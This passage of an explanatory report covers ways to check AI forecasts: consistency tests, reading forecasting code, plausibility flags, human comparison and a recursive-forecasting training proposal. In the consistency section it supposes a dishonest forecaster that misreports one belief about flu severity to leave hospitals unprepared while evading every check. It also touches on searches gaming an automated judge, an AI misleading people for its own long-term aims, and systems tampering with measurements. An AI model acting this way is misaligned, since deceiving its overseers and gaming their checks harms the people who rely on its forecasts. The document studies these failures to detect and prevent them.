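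These checks also work on forecasts that no one can score for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share prices on single days two, five and ten years ahead. Its guaranteed losses were 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times those on questions about the next day. A low score on such a test would be a reason to be cautious about a model's forecast for 2040.

### Consistent answers can be wrong or dishonest

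Finding a contradiction is easier than knowing how to fix it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to make both 45%. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, that change would raise the first forecast, which was already correct, to 45%.

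When they applied this kind of correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, it removed every measured contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model with no special training for the task also removed every contradiction, but it made the score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues got a better result by training a model to compare the reasons behind the conflicting forecasts. The trained model removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the score improved by only 2.7%. A person checking forecasts may also find contradictions most useful for deciding which explanations to read.

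In Potash's puzzles, large contradictions accompanied large errors in every model. This is partly inevitable, because two very different answers to the same question can't both be close to the truth. But even when a model's answers agreed closely, its direct answer was off by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error came from puzzles that used words such as "usually", which the models had to turn into numbers.

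A forecaster can also be consistent because it is absurdly overconfident. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% would never lose to a Dutch book. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that some of the apparent improvement in larger models came from answers that were more "confidently degenerate". Its betting measure could not distinguish this from real coherence.

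A dishonest forecaster can pass every check by misreporting one belief and working out all its other answers from the false value. Suppose its real estimates are a 50% chance that a new flu strain is severe, an 80% chance of a surge if the strain is severe, and a 20% chance if it is mild. Its honest forecast of a surge is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. To keep hospitals unprepared, it could report only a 10% chance that the strain is severe. Its surge forecast would then be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and a bettor could find no contradiction in its answers.

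Consistency still makes the lie harder to hide. The forecaster must say that the strain is probably mild whenever anyone asks, and a virologist may be able to test that within days. It must also give false answers about next week's admissions in places where the strain has already arrived. Testers who can't check the surge forecast can therefore look for related questions they can check sooner. This works only if somebody thinks of the right question, and a forecaster that understood the disease far better than its testers might choose a false claim they couldn't test.

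### Reading the program

Most hub forecasts come from programs, and Google's team published the best ones that its system wrote for the retrospective study. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a modeller who had helped submit forecasts to the COVID-19 hub, describes several of them. One combined a statistical model that adapts quickly to recent trends with a renewal equation, a standard way to describe how infection spreads:

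new infections = R × (w₁ × last week's infections + w₂ × the previous week's infections + …)

R is the reproduction number, and the weights w describe how soon infected people pass the infection on. If R is 1.2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the last two weeks had 300 and 200 infections, the equation predicts 1.2 × (210 + 60) = 324 infections.

A reader can check that the weights add up to 1 and that nothing else enters the sum. A tester can also double all the past counts while holding R fixed. The forecast should double to 648. If it doesn't, the program contains something besides the equation, which might be a sensible allowance for growing immunity or a correction that happened to fit one winter's data.

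Automated searches make this kind of drift likely. The search keeps changes that improve the score, so a program that starts as a renewal equation can gradually turn into curve fitting while its description stays the same. A single search can also produce hundreds of versions, far more than a person would want to read. Martinson and colleagues added their automated judge to deal with this problem, and they report that in tests on past data it keeps programs consistent with the structure of the intended theory.

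This matters most when conditions change. A curve fitted to ten ordinary winters contains no information about a virus that spreads twice as fast, but a transmission model at least includes a rate of spread that an epidemiologist can change.

A search can exploit flaws in an automated judge, just as it can exploit flaws in a score. If the search keeps only programs that pass the judge, it will also keep any that pass by mistake, and a longer search will find more of them. If the judge is a language model, it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Developers could estimate the risk by giving the judge programs with known departures from the theory and counting how many it catches.

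Code that implements its method correctly can still give a bad forecast. If the real value of R is 1.5, the equation should have predicted 405 infections instead of 324, but reading the code won't reveal that. It also won't reveal a fault in the data, such as the use of corrected hospital figures in Google's retrospective test.

The blog post adds that some of the strongest forecasting programs used deep learning and were harder to explain. Reading a neural network's code is not enough to explain its forecasts, because they depend on numbers it learned from data, and those numbers have no obvious meaning individually. A person can still change the inputs and see how the forecast changes, but this tests only the changes they thought to try.

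### Does the forecast look plausible?

Some errors are visible in the forecast itself. Software can reject a negative number of admissions, or a forecast whose 97.5th percentile is below its median. Plausibility checks compare a forecast with the disease's past behavior. They might flag a forecast that rises faster in one week than a state's admissions ever have, or one whose range narrows for later weeks.

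*PLANES* (Nagraj, Benefield and colleagues, 2025) combines several checks of this kind into one score, which users can calculate for different places and periods. The method also applies to the reported data that forecasters start from. In a case like the false spike in Ohio's COVID-19 deaths, it could flag both the spike, before teams used it, and the wild forecasts that followed.

An accurate forecast of something unprecedented can also trigger a flag, as the lone correct forecast of the Delta wave might have. A hub should therefore look into the data and code behind a flagged forecast rather than delete it.

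People can also make their own forecast before looking at the model's. In a study published in 2022, Bosse and colleagues compared the hub's ensemble of models with researchers and volunteers who forecast COVID-19 in Germany and Poland by judgement. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had a WIS 11% better than the ensemble's for cases, even though the people were overconfident, but 26% worse for deaths.

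The difference makes sense if people are better at allowing for news that models don't use, such as a coming change in restrictions, while models are better at estimating how many deaths will follow from cases already reported. If so, human forecasts are a better check on a model's predictions of cases than of deaths, because an epidemiologist who disagrees about cases may have information the model lacks. Disagreement about next week's deaths is more likely to come from the epidemiologist's mistake.

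Those models were not superhuman, and the people's forecasts of cases were more accurate. If a model were much better than people at forecasting, most disagreements would come from human error. A person's forecast would still be useful if the person could say what it was based on. For example, if someone says that schools reopen on Monday and that the model has no data on schools, others can confirm both claims, even if the model has the better record.

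### Long-range answers that only look good

During training, developers can reward a model for accuracy only on questions that resolve quickly. For forecasts that won't resolve for years, they have to reward whatever looks good to a person or another model at the time, which may teach the model to be persuasive instead of accurate.

Arun illustrates this with an imaginary AI in 2032. Its forecasts a week or two ahead are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best superforecasters. When its users ask in August about November's presidential election, its answer is more polished than its short-range ones, but events soon contradict its reasoning, even on points it should have been able to predict. It could have made a better forecast, but its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

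Arun's proposal, called recursive forecasting, breaks the long forecast into short ones. In October, the developers ask the AI to predict who will win, and score its answer against the result in November. In September, they ask it to predict its October answer, and score that prediction when October comes. In August, they ask it to predict its September prediction. The AI gets its reward for each forecast within a month.

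This should encourage honesty at every step. The October answer is scored against the actual result, so under a proper score the AI's best answer is its honest probability. Now suppose that in September the AI expects new polls to leave a candidate with either an 80% or a 40% chance of winning, each equally likely. Under a squared-error score, its best prediction of the October answer is the average, 60%, which is also its honest probability in September that the candidate will win. The same argument applies to August, and to a chain of any length.

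The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems when rewards come late. In that method, a system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from its current situation s, and adjusts it when it reaches the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, r is any reward received on the way, and γ discounts later rewards. In the election example r is 0 and γ is 1, so training moves the August forecast towards September's. If August's was 60%, September's is 70% and α is 0.1, the August forecast rises to 61%. Temporal difference learning mainly aims to make a system better at predicting. Arun hopes recursive forecasting could also draw good answers from a system that can already give them, perhaps before any training on the chain, if the system understands how it will be rewarded.

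The final result is essential because monthly answers that were all 30 points too high would agree with one another and earn full rewards until the outcome arrived. Developers must keep control of the last measurement, and the forecast must have little influence on the event. The AI also has to believe that the developers will carry out the plan, since a model that thinks it is in a test has no reason to expect the later rewards. Arun warns against training other systems to earn good forecasts, because that would give them a reason to tamper with the measurements.

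Small biases can also add up. Suppose that at every step the AI adds 3 points towards the optimistic answer, on top of the bias it predicts in its later answers. Its October forecast is then 3 points too high, September's 6 and August's 9. Training can correct this because each forecast is on average 3 points above the next, but it needs enough chains to distinguish that gap from changes caused by ordinary news.

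Arun designed recursive forecasting for an AI that cares mainly about being rewarded soon after it answers. An AI with its own long-term aims might give up some reward to mislead people about one important event. The method also does little to help someone judge a single long-range forecast today, beyond giving some reason to think the AI was trying.

Arun's post makes the argument but reports no experiment. A forecast hub would be a good place to test it directly, because the hub's questions resolve within a month. Developers could train one copy of a model on a chain of weekly forecasts and another on the final counts alone, then compare their four-week forecasts on a new season. The test would still cover a much shorter period than a forecast for 2040, which would need a chain of more than 150 monthly forecasts.
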